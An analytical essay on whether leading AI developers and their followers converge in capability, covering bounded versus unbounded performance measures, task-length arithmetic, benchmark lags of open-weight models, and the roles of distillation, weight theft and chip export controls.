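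Users don't choose a language model for its loss, and a difference of 0.01 is hard to interpret. *Meek Models* offers one interpretation based on how much text an ideal judge would need to tell which of two models predicts it better. For 95% confidence, the expected number of tokens is about 2.65 divided by the gap in loss. That gives 13 tokens when the gap peaks, 30 after ten years and 220 after twenty. Since 220 tokens is only a long paragraph, an ideal judge could still distinguish the models after twenty years, though a human judge would need far more text.

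The paper also converts loss into scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. The difference in scores starts small, grows and then disappears, much like the difference in loss. If a task requires several correct answers in a row, the leader's advantage lasts longer.

After twenty years, the follower's removable loss is only 0.01 higher than the leader's, but about 52 times as large. If the remaining errors are what matter, the leader is further ahead than ever, as measured by that ratio.

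### Bounded and unbounded measures

Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, work out which measures lead to convergence. The group, which includes all three people who wrote *Meek Models*, assumes that performance P depends smoothly on effective compute and never falls as compute rises. At time t, the leader's compute is b^t × C₀ and the follower's is a^t × C₀, with b greater than a and both greater than 1. A measure is "meek" if the difference in performance goes to zero as t grows for every such a and b, and "mighty" otherwise.

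Every bounded measure is meek, meaning that the leader's advantage on it eventually vanishes. Both developers' compute grows without limit, so both climb the same curve. Because that curve keeps rising but cannot pass a maximum, it must approach some highest value. The leader gets close to that value first, but the follower approaches it too, so the difference between them shrinks toward zero.

An unbounded measure with regular growth is meek only if it grows more slowly than log log C, the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. (Regular growth here means that the slope of P, plotted against log log C, eventually stops switching between rising and falling.)

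The double logarithm arises because the two developers' compute grows exponentially at different rates. The logarithm of each developer's compute grows in a straight line, and the leader's line is steeper. With the growth factors from *Meek Models*, the leader's logarithm is eventually about 1.93 times the follower's. Taking the logarithm again turns that constant ratio into a constant lead of ln(1.93), or about 0.66.

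The performance gap that this distance produces depends on the slope of P along the scale. The gap falls to zero if the slope does, stays constant if the slope is constant, and grows without limit if the slope does.

Hardly any unbounded measure passes this test, because log log C grows very slowly. It is about 3.8 for 10^20 operations and 4.1 for 10^26, and doubling it from 3.8 would take about 10^921 operations. In practice, a measure that keeps rising noticeably with compute will favour the developer whose spending grows faster.

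The test is easier to pass when one company trails another by a fixed time. If the leader always has 2.4 times the follower's compute, taking just one logarithm of compute (C) makes the gap constant. The boundary is therefore log C. The gap stays constant on a measure that rises linearly with log C, and the companies converge on any measure that rises more slowly.

Fogelson and colleagues also prove that their classification does not depend on exponential growth. The same measures are still meek if both developers' compute grows only as a power of time, such as t² for one and t³ for the other, although convergence then takes longer.

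A scale without a maximum doesn't guarantee a lasting lead either. Elo ratings can rise indefinitely in principle, but the Hex programs' ratings stopped rising once the programs played perfectly. Whether a lead lasts depends on the performance developers achieve with more compute.

### One system measured in two ways

The most important lesson of the 2026 paper is that the same system can converge with its rival on one measure and diverge from it on another. Suppose a task consists of many steps, the system gets each step right with probability p, and one mistake ruins the task. It completes n steps with probability p^n. The longest task it can complete half the time is therefore

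n = ln(0.5)/ln(p).

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) derives this formula. A system that is 99% accurate on each step can manage 69 steps, and one that is 99.9% accurate can manage 693. Raising accuracy by less than one percentage point therefore lets a system manage a task ten times as long.

Fogelson and colleagues connect the error rate to the loss law. If reducible loss is small, the chance of an error in a short piece of work is roughly the loss per token times the number of tokens. The error rate should then fall with compute the same way loss does. The table below assumes this, uses the growth factors from *Meek Models*, and starts both systems at a 1% error rate per step.

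| Year | Leader's error rate | Follower's error rate | Gap (percentage points) | Leader's task length | Follower's task length | Gap (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 0 | 69 | 69 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.13% | 0.35% | 0.22 | 536 | 199 | 336 |
| 10 | 0.017% | 0.12% | 0.10 | 4,140 | 576 | 3,570 |
| 20 | 0.0003% | 0.014% | 0.01 | 248,000 | 4,790 | 243,000 |

By year 20 the two systems' error rates are almost equal, but the leader can complete tasks about 50 times as long as the other can.

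Which one matters depends on the user. Fogelson and colleagues imagine two software engineers who use AI to write code. One checks the work every few hours and wants as few mistakes as possible between checks. For this engineer, a cheap model will eventually be almost as good as the best. The other wants to hand over the longest possible project and will always benefit from a stronger model.

The same applies to contests. Two chess programs can both beat every human even if one is much stronger than the other, so the difference between them matters only when they play each other. For some dangerous uses of AI, such as guiding a novice through the key steps of making a weapon, a system that crosses a certain threshold may be able to do most of the harm. If so, a follower that crosses it years later has closed most of the gap that matters.

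Real systems break some of the formula's assumptions. Sinha and colleagues tested this by giving language models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. At each turn, the models received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Most were almost perfect on the first turn, but when they had to answer without reasoning first, even the best fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. This was partly because having their own earlier mistakes in the context made further mistakes more likely.

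Models that reasoned before answering did not have this problem and could carry out many more steps. In 2025, GPT-5 could carry out more than 2,100 steps in a single turn, while Claude 4 Sonnet could carry out 432. If the formula held exactly, error rates of about 0.03% and 0.16% per step would explain the whole difference. The two models would have scored almost the same on a test of single steps.

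### Where the convergence results stop applying

Both papers treat improvements in algorithms as equally useful to everyone. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) finds that large developers have benefited more. The researchers trained small language models with and without many of the past decade's innovations. Most innovations reduced the compute needed by the same modest factor at every scale tested. The big exception was the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, which replaced the older LSTM design. The Transformer needed about 8 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times less to reach a lower one.

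They estimate by extrapolation that the total saving since 2012 is about 3,360-fold for training runs of 1.3 × 10^22 operations, the size that the trend among notable AI models gives for 2023. For a very small training run of 10^16 operations, it may have been only about 20-fold. That is roughly 2.1 times a year for large developers and 1.3 for small ones. With these two rates in place of the shared factor of 2.8, the gap in loss closes far more slowly, peaking at 0.40 after five years and falling to 0.31 after ten and 0.13 after twenty. This is a pessimistic case, since the follower starts with 10^20 operations and would get more of the benefit than a developer with 10^16.

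Other evidence is more favorable to small developers. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) find that the compute needed to reach modest capability fell by a factor of up to 8,000 over the period they studied. Some of that reduction came from techniques particular to one developer, which rivals may not have had. Fogelson and colleagues argue that neither secrecy nor a scale advantage prevents eventual convergence on bounded measures, as long as shared progress does not stop completely.

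The proof for bounded measures also assumes that both developers are on the same curve, with the same maximum. That assumption can fail in reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times and training rewards the successful attempts. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 hours of chip time to study how performance grows with this kind of training. Success rates on mathematics problems followed S-curves that levelled off at different heights for different training methods. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61%.

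If the leader alone knew about that change, a follower with unlimited compute would remain nine percentage points behind. The follower could close the gap by learning the method, but the cause would be imitation rather than a shared ceiling. Many of the other choices that Khatri and colleagues tested mainly affected how quickly a model approached its ceiling, so a follower using a worse method would reach roughly the same ceiling later.

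*Meek Models* attributes convergence to all the models learning to predict the same fixed body of human text. As they improve, they run out of common patterns to learn and move on to rarer and rarer ones. *Meek Models* leaves open whether its result holds for models that learn from their own output or from data chosen as training proceeds. Such models may learn skills that human text doesn't contain, so two developers' models could learn different things. Reinforcement learning, in which models learn from their own output, already makes up a substantial part of training, so this uncertainty applies to today's leading systems.

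They also make an exception for adversarial settings, where an opponent looks for situations that a system handles badly. A tiny difference in average loss could hide a weakness that decides the contest. Averages are also a poor guide when the best competitor takes the whole prize, however small the margin.

Even where convergence is certain, it may come too late to matter. Fogelson and colleagues illustrate this with METR's measurements of task length, comparing the leading systems with a follower that matched them when GPT-4 came out in March 2023 but did not increase its spending afterwards. With the constants in their published code, the gap in success rates peaks at about 10 percentage points in early 2025 for four-minute tasks, about 34 points in late 2026 for one-hour tasks, and about 47 points around the start of 2028 for four-hour tasks. Fogelson and colleagues call these curves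 stylised estimates, not forecasts.

Progress has been faster than they assumed. Their curve has the leading systems completing tasks of about eight hours in November 2026, whereas Kinniment and colleagues report up to 27 hours on a newer set of tasks. The gaps may therefore peak sooner, but they should still open later and grow larger on harder tasks.

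## Are today's leading AI systems converging?

The best systems from the leading American companies are close together in most rankings. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are about three to seven months behind, depending on the test. That lag has changed little in a year, but AI is improving so fast that the gap in capability is probably growing. Tests make the systems look more alike than they are because scores can't go above a maximum, and there is little sign that capability itself has reached a ceiling.

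### Rankings by human vote

The Arena is a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. It turns the votes into ratings that work like Elo ratings in chess. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* lists four companies whose best models were within 25 points of one another in March: Anthropic (1,503), xAI (1,495), Google (1,494) and OpenAI (1,481).

The table shows this and other leads from the same report. The last column gives the share of votes that the Elo formula predicts for the leader, counting a tie as half a vote.

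| Comparison | Date | Lead in points | Leader's share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI over Google | Early 2023 | 205 | 76% |
| First over fourth model | Early 2025 | 97 | 64% |
| First over fourth company | March 2026 | 22 | 53% |
| Best US over best Chinese model | February 2025 | 5 | 51% |
| Best US over best Chinese model | March 2026 | 39 | 56% |
| Best closed over best open-weight model | May 2023 | 174 | 73% |
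| Best closed over best open-weight model | August 2024 | 7 | 51% |
| Best closed over best open-weight model | March 2026 | 49 | 57% |

The top companies have converged. America's lead over China and closed models' lead over open-weight models both nearly vanished, then partly returned.

Stanford HAI considers the gap between the US and China effectively closed and puts it at 2.7%, which is the 39-point difference in Elo ratings divided by the Chinese model's rating. That percentage means little, because only differences between Elo ratings matter. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would cut it to 1.6% without changing any predicted share of votes. The American model's 56% share is easier to interpret, since it means users would prefer that model only slightly more often than the Chinese one.

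Votes can also hide differences in ability. When both models answer a question well, people may choose by tone or layout, though the ratings above include a correction for style. Hard questions should reveal differences between models better than easy ones, much as unbalanced openings do for chess programs. Companies may also adapt their models to the Arena. Stanford HAI cites a 2025 analysis by Singh and colleagues, which found that training on extra Arena-style data improved scores on tests derived from the Arena.

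### How far behind are open-weight models?

The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. A blogger, scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, explains the method. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope s, which describes how sharply scores respond to capability. In the usual form of this model, the expected score is

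1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D))).

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. No benchmark score can exceed 100%, but capability (C) has no maximum, so the index can keep rising as long as some benchmarks are still hard.

Between January and May 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months and 8 index points. Eight points is about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated the lag at three months and the gap at around 7 points. The change is small given the uncertainty in the index. For example, the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 scores 151.6, with an uncertainty range of 148 to 159, which overlaps GPT-5.5's range of 155 to 166.

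In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the AI researcher Raschka (2026) gives a more recent estimate using the Progress Index, which the AI-testing company Artificial Analysis builds with the same kind of statistics as Epoch AI's index. For each open-weight model, Raschka finds the first day a publicly available closed model scored at least as high. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The leading model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

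The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released Kimi's weights on November 4. It then grew by a day each day because no better open-weight model came out. An estimate made just after a release therefore shows a shorter lag than one made just before the next. On release day, the lag was 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and 95 for Kimi K3 in 2026, with no clear trend.

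These figures also allow a comparison between countries, because the leading open-weight models are mostly Chinese. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind the closed models, so it trailed Kimi by about three months.

Open-weight models lag further behind on some skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its findings, reports a lag of six to seven months on cybersecurity benchmarks in October 2026, and about seven months on a test of reasoning about photos of half-built IKEA furniture. A model half a year behind can still be dangerous. The open-weight GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 each.

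There is some evidence that open-weight models have been catching up on hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a mid-2026 study by the UK's AI Security Institute, found that they lagged the frontier by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The institute gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. It also tested models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

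On the short tasks, the open-weight GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier, but on the long simulated attack it got only about as far as a closed model nearly seven months older. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it had fewer such simulations. AISI also warns that open-weight models may not soon repeat the large jumps that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

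### Why the answer depends on the test

A model's measured lag behind the frontier can differ by several months depending on the index. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, scaling01 put it about 1.5 months behind the American frontier on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, but more than five months behind on Epoch AI's index. According to scaling01, agent tasks and short coding problems made up 58% of the Intelligence Index, and Kimi K3 was particularly good at coding. On FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, it scored lower than a seven-month-old OpenAI model.

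Trends also depend on the test. In *Prediction*, Dborin (2026) fitted a trend line to open-weight models' lag on the Intelligence Index and found that it would reach zero around December 3, 2026. On that day, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days, though on a different index, the Progress Index. Dborin had also doubted the trend line, because the average lag across 18 separate benchmarks had stayed at just under five months throughout the period. Open-weight models had closed most of a 15-month lag in coding but had slipped somewhat further behind on most other benchmarks.

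*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), a study by the research firm SemiAnalysis, argues that no fixed set of benchmarks can measure models across the whole period. People design a benchmark to separate the models of its time, and it stops being useful once nearly all models do well on it. The study therefore divides the period into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents) and tests each era's models on benchmarks from that era.

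They find that the gap moves in cycles. A leading company pulls ahead with an advance, then the others work out how it was done and catch up. With each new era, the time open-weight models took to match the era's first closed model halved. This is the clearest evidence that the lag is shrinking, but the leaders have usually released better models by the time a follower matches that first one.

In October 2026, a change of tests made the gap between the leading model and the best open-weight model look much wider. Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced several tests in its Intelligence Index with harder ones, and tests with private questions or answers now make up 60% of the index. The best open-weight model had been 3 points behind the leader on the previous version. On the new version, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46, 12 points behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. Moonshot had not yet released Kimi's weights,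 and the best models that anyone could download scored 32.

Models do not fall nine points behind overnight, so most of the jump presumably comes from the new tests. One possible reason is that developers cannot train their models on private questions. Another is that the new version dropped easy questions. Its physics test, CritPt, originally had 70 questions, but Artificial Analysis removed the 30 that seven leading models had solved in all five attempts. On the remaining 40, GPT-6 Astra scores 72% and Kimi K3.1 Pro 45%, a gap of 27 points. If both models solved all 30 easy questions, they would score 84% and 69% on the full test, a gap of 15 points.

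The revised index also separates the leading American companies somewhat. Anthropic and OpenAI had the top five models, and Google's best was 8 points behind the leader. The order varies more on individual tests, where six models from five companies each lead at least one of the nine. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, has the highest score on a test of work in a computer terminal. Systems with similar overall scores can therefore have quite different strengths.

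Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses METR's data to compare the length of tasks that open and closed models can complete. It estimates that open models are about 4.4 months behind and that closed models can handle tasks 1.74 times as long. It also reports that task length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed models.

Read literally, this means that open models are improving faster and would catch up in about eleven months. If the labels are the wrong way round, closed models will handle tasks 3.2 times as long as open models can a year later. The ratio of 1.74 supports the literal reading, because it is what closed models would gain in 4.4 months if the length of the tasks they can handle doubled every 5.5 months. But METR's latest doubling time for leading models is 3.6 months, much closer to the figure labelled "open". Mozilla's estimate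 is therefore weak evidence for either a closing or a widening gap.

### Is a ceiling bringing them together?

If the leading systems were near a ceiling, their progress would be slowing, but METR's measurements show no slowdown. In March 2025, METR estimated that the length of tasks AI systems can complete was doubling about every seven months. Kinniment and colleagues have since reported a doubling time of 3.6 months, which means a tenfold increase every year. The two estimates use different sets of tasks, so comparing them does not show exactly how much progress has sped up.

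METR reached a similar conclusion in its other work at Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's finding that nothing in the evidence showed a bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns. ("RSI" means recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) METR cautions that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted could support several interpretations.

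Task length is easiest to measure where a computer can check the answer. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR also asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff judged none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Training by trial and error is harder on such work because what counts as success is unclear. If today's methods have a ceiling, it may appear first in tasks like these, but one low score doesn't show that performance has levelled off.

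Tests, on the other hand, often become too easy for the leading models. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis removed GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from its index because those models had nearly reached the maximum score.

Nearly perfect scores can conceal unreliable performance and differences between models. In an experiment at Google, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026, *Humanity's First Exam*) gave 18 models 544 questions that people find easy, in groups of four closely related ones. On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly. When the researchers required consistent success across repeated tries and related questions, the same models averaged 86%, with scores from 80.5% to 92.4%, and the spread grew from two percentage points to 12.

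Much of that extra spread is arithmetic. A model with 96% accuracy gets four independent answers all correct 85% of the time, while a model with 98% accuracy does so 92% of the time. The models had come close to the maximum score on easy questions, which doesn't show how they compare on hard ones.

Test ceilings do not explain all of the catching up, however. On an index that stops at 100, a leader near the top has less room to gain points, so followers may seem to be improving faster than they are. To correct for this, scaling01 stretched the Intelligence Index's scale towards its ends. Two Chinese developers, Moonshot and Z.ai, still had faster peak rates of improvement than the American companies. scaling01 considers several explanations, including that following is easier than leading, that developers train for the skills that public tests reward, and that some developers use distillation.

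### The same lag, a larger gap

At the rate of progress METR now measures, a system three months behind the leader can complete tasks a little over half as long as the leader can, and one seven months behind can complete tasks about a quarter as long.

When progress speeds up, a follower can trail by fewer months and still be just as far behind in capability. For example, if the lag falls from eight months to four while the doubling time for task length falls from 7.2 months to 3.6, the leader can still complete tasks about 2.2 times as long as the follower can. The shorter lags that AISI and SemiAnalysis found may therefore mean only that everyone is progressing faster.

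Measured in hours on METR's tasks, the gap between the best public models and their followers is probably widening quickly. When the best models reach 27 hours, a follower four months behind reaches about 12.5, a gap of 14.5 hours. A year earlier, at the same rate of growth, the figures would have been 2.7 and 1.25 hours, a gap of less than an hour and a half. These figures are calculated from a trend and assume a steady lag, which most of the general indexes roughly show.

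Index points also don't convert neatly into time, because new models raise scores in jumps, some much larger than others. On the Progress Index, Kimi K3.1 Pro is 14 points ahead of Amazon's Ergo and 31 points behind Claude Fable 5.2, yet Raschka's method converts these gaps into similar lags of 84 and 93 days.

### Models that the rankings miss

Public rankings include only models that testers can use, and Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Claude Mythos Preview by February 24, 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. Anthropic then gave the model only to selected organisations. Epoch AI later combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and found the model around seven months ahead of the trend, a jump that a ranking of generally available models would not have shown.

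scaling01 distinguishes two kinds of lag. The backward-looking lag, which Raschka and most others measure, is how long ago the leader had the follower's present ability. The forward-looking lag is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present ability. In July, scaling01 forecast that Moonshot would match Mythos Preview in late December, eight to nine months after Mythos Preview's announcement.

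Moonshot was probably somewhat faster. Kimi K3.1 Pro scores higher than Claude Fable 5 on the Progress Index, and scaling01 estimated that Fable 5 was only about one point below Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's index. Moonshot released Kimi's weights almost seven months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Moonshot was only 64 days behind on the release day by the usual backward-looking measure.

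## What lets followers catch up when there is no ceiling?

Followers can stay within months of a leader that is still improving, because much of what the leader learns also reaches them. They read its research, hire its staff and train on its models' answers, and they may steal the models themselves. They also benefit from cheaper chips, which are available to many developers at once. A leader or its government can block some of these channels, so catching up this way is less dependable than convergence at a ceiling.

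### Shared methods and cheaper chips

Published research lets followers skip the failed experiments that came before a discovery. Google researchers published the Transformer in 2017, for example, and Google's rivals built their own language models on it.

The yearly growth rates in *Meek Models*, 1.4-fold for hardware and 2.8-fold for algorithms, give a rough idea of how much followers gain from shared progress. If a model costs $100 million to train today, a follower could match it a year later for about $71 million with cheaper hardware alone, or about $26 million with better algorithms as well. Cutting the cost by 90% would take almost seven years with hardware alone and 20 months with both.

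At these rates, shared progress would keep a follower about ten months behind if it has a tenth of the leader's computing power and expands it just as fast. To stay seven months behind, it would need about a fifth of the leader's computing power, and to stay three months behind, about half. Open-weight developers are three to seven months behind, so any with less computing power than their lag would require are presumably getting help in other ways.

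### Staff, stolen weights and knowing what works

People who change employers take unpublished knowledge with them, including which ideas failed. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and it is now one of OpenAI's closest rivals. Less knowledge probably leaks from the United States to China this way. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* puts early-career researchers' salaries at OpenAI and Anthropic at about twice those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for purchasing power. It adds that the vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

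Some employees take confidential material as well as what they remember. In 2024, the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

Stealing a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, would close the gap fastest. At one byte per weight, a model with 3 trillion weights takes up about three terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. The thief doesn't have to train anything and needs only enough chips to run the model. But the weights don't reveal how to build the next model, so the thief falls behind again when the leader releases one.

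In 2023, someone posted the weights of Meta's first Llama model online about a week after Meta began sharing them with approved researchers. There is little public evidence about how often anyone steals weights that developers keep private.

A follower also benefits from knowing that something can be done. Suppose there are ten equally promising methods, only one works, and each takes a month to test. The first developer needs five and a half months on average, and cannot be sure that any of the ten will work. A rival that knows which one works needs one month. A rival that knows only that one of them works may need as long as the first developer, but it has no reason to give up after four failures.

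This effect is hard to measure because developers usually reveal something about their method along with the result. When OpenAI announced its first reasoning model in September 2024, it hid most of the model's reasoning but disclosed that it had used reinforcement learning. DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, four months later. The US government alleges that DeepSeek also trained R1 on American models' answers.

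### How distillation works

Distillation originally meant training a "student" model to match the probabilities that a "teacher" model gives to each possible answer. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains that developers now usually collect a stronger model's answers and train their own model to predict them. Any paying customer of the stronger model can do this.

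Distillation is attractive to developers short of computing power because they can reuse the answer to one expensive query many times. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, describes a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and had another OpenAI model translate them, which gave them 10,750 examples in two languages. They used these to further train one of Alibaba's Qwen models.

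*The Distillation Game* (2026) measures the effect on Llama-3.2-3B, a very small open-weight model. The experimenters trained copies of it on worked solutions from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models, then tested them on school-level word problems (GSM8K) and harder competition problems (MATH).

| Extra training | Score on GSM8K | Score on MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| Questions and final answers | 3.4% | 11.3% |
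| Worked solutions from commercial models | 52–55% | 12–16% |

The worked solutions made a very large difference on the easier test, but on the harder one they added at most about five percentage points beyond the gain from questions and answers alone. The starting scores are so low that some of the improvement may come from learning how to set out an answer. Results for such a small student model are also weak evidence of how much distillation helps a model close to the frontier.

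Companies can make distillation less useful by hiding their models' reasoning. In the same experiments, training on summaries of the reasoning helped the student, but less than training on the full text. According to Constantin's *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (2026), OpenAI says users linked to the Chinese company Moonshot tried to extract hidden reasoning from OpenAI's models.

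### How much of the catch-up does distillation explain?

In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of distilling American models on an industrial scale. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the agencies say the companies have extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They call distillation the "critical core" of the companies' AI development and say it makes that development much faster and cheaper.

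According to the agencies, the companies use resellers that disguise where requests come from, and they share premium subscriptions among teams of developers. If one route stops working, their software automatically switches to another.

The advisory gives few details that outsiders could check, and some of them conflict. NSA, CISA and FBI list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But those two models came out in August and September 2025, months after R1's release in January. This is a reason for caution about the agencies' stronger claims, though it doesn't show that DeepSeek did no distilling.

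China's Commerce Ministry replied the next day that the allegations were groundless. A spokesperson called distillation a common and neutral technique that American companies also use, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in a Chinese state-run newspaper. In July, the ministry had said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models (CNA, *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples*, 2026). Distillation is not illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' answers to build competing systems. The Chinese reply is mainly about whether distillation is legitimate, rather than how much it helps followers catch up.

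Reuters's sources disagreed about how much distillation has helped Chinese models catch up. A US official said Washington believes industrial-scale distillation is the main reason they have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was one of several factors, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), a researcher's blog post, similarly argues that training on stronger models' answers is an efficient way to start teaching a model to reason, but is far from the main source of Chinese progress.

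The amount of text involved is small by the standards of AI training. Anthropic has linked more than 23 million exchanges with its Claude models to Moonshot. At an assumed 1,000 tokens each, that would be 23 billion tokens, or about 0.15% of the 15.5 trillion that Moonshot used to train Kimi K2 in 2025. Distilled text therefore cannot have replaced ordinary training data, but a small amount of carefully chosen text can have a large effect late in training.

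The two sides may also be describing different things. Suppose a Chinese model would be ten months behind without distillation and is four months behind with it. Distillation would then explain most of the narrowing of the gap, even if the developer's own work produced nearly all of the model's ability.

According to an anonymous source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Z.AI missed its planned November 2026 release of GLM-5.5, its next flagship model, partly because of better safeguards against distillation. A person familiar with Moonshot said the safeguards had slowed its work too. Distillation evidently matters, but a delay of a few months doesn't show whether it is the main way followers catch up. If it is, their lag should keep growing while the safeguards hold.

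Blocking access is also hard to sustain. Constantin reports that Moonshot has turned to Google's and Meta's models instead. Lambert notes in *How distillation is used today* that the best open-weight models are now strong enough to be teachers, so labs no longer need access to Claude or GPT. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that losing access would be only a temporary setback, and would hurt independent companies more than large technology companies with plenty of their own data.

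### What preserves a lead

Computing power is the hardest advantage for followers to copy. A published method is of limited use to a developer that cannot afford to run it at full scale. More computing power also helps researchers find new methods, because they can test more ideas. Epoch AI points out that OpenAI and Google, which both have plenty of computing power, developed scaling laws, reasoning models and modern language models based on the Transformer.

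Secret algorithms and private data can also preserve a lead. Fogelson and colleagues note that some innovations work only with one company's combination of models, hardware and software, so a rival that learned of them might gain little. But private data doesn't always favour the leader. Interconnected rates ByteDance's video data at least as highly as Google's.

Selling access to a model pays for the next one but also gives customers answers they can distil. A company can keep outsiders from doing this by withholding its best model, as Anthropic did when it limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations. The company then gives up most of the revenue. Governments can also restrict access. According to Chen and Li, the US government has used export controls to temporarily limit foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models.

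The three US agencies recommend a less drastic option, which is to keep selling access but give suspected distillers subtly worse answers. However, a company could mistake an ordinary heavy user for a distiller.

### What chip controls can do

Distillation weakens controls on chips, because a Chinese developer that buys answers from an American model benefits from computing done on American chips. Renting chips abroad has had a similar effect, and a US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 is meant to stop such renting. Anyone who supplies American chips to a data centre outside the United States now needs an export licence if that data centre provides Chinese companies with more than the equivalent of about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026).

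A cluster of 750 H100 chips is very small for training a leading model. Running at 40% of their top speed, the chips would need about two years to carry out 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a common estimate of the computing used to train GPT-4, which came out in 2023.

Moonshot rents much of its computing power abroad and expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses that access entirely. If each new model were still two months behind the leader on release, and Moonshot published nothing in between, going from six months between releases to a year would raise its average lag from five months to eight.

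Fogelson and colleagues argue that controls on computing power only delay a rival on measures that have a maximum, but can sustain a gap on measures that don't. If a measure has a maximum, the rival will eventually catch up as long as its hardware and algorithms keep improving exponentially, even at a slower rate than the leader's.

For example, suppose controls leave a rival with a tenth of the leader's computing power, and both increase their computing power at the same rate. Under the loss law in *Meek Models*, the rival's error rate stays at about 1.43 times the leader's.

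| Leader's error rate per step | Rival's error rate per step | Gap (percentage points) | Leader's task length | Rival's task length | Gap (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.43% | 0.43 | 69 | 48 | 21 |
| 0.1% | 0.143% | 0.043 | 693 | 484 | 209 |

As both systems improve, the gap in error rates shrinks to a tenth of its size, while the gap in task length grows tenfold.

The same controls can therefore work against some capabilities in a field and fail against others. In hacking, they would only delay a rival's system from reliably exploiting a known software flaw, but they might permanently limit how many targets the rival can attack at once, or how quickly. Fogelson and colleagues suggest that the number of targets and the speed of attack may both be unbounded.

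Controls also give Chinese companies a reason to find other suppliers. Z.AI has already switched on part of a data centre that uses Chinese chips, and Moonshot plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. If those chips improve quickly enough, the controls will delay these companies for less time.

### Imitation compared with a ceiling

A follower that depends on imitation can fall further behind if the leader stops it from copying. Suppose the leader's capability doubles every year and the follower copies it a year later, so the follower always has half the leader's capability. If the leader then blocks all copying and the follower's own research adds only 20% a year, the follower will have about a ninth of the leader's capability after three years.

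Being cut off matters much less under a ceiling of 100 points. Suppose the leader is at 96.9 and halves its remaining distance to the ceiling every year. The follower is at 93.75 when it loses access, and from then on each halving takes it four years. The gap grows slightly at first, from 3.1 points to 3.7, but after eight years it is about 1.5 and still shrinking. Even an isolated follower eventually catches up if its own research never stops and can reach the same ceiling.

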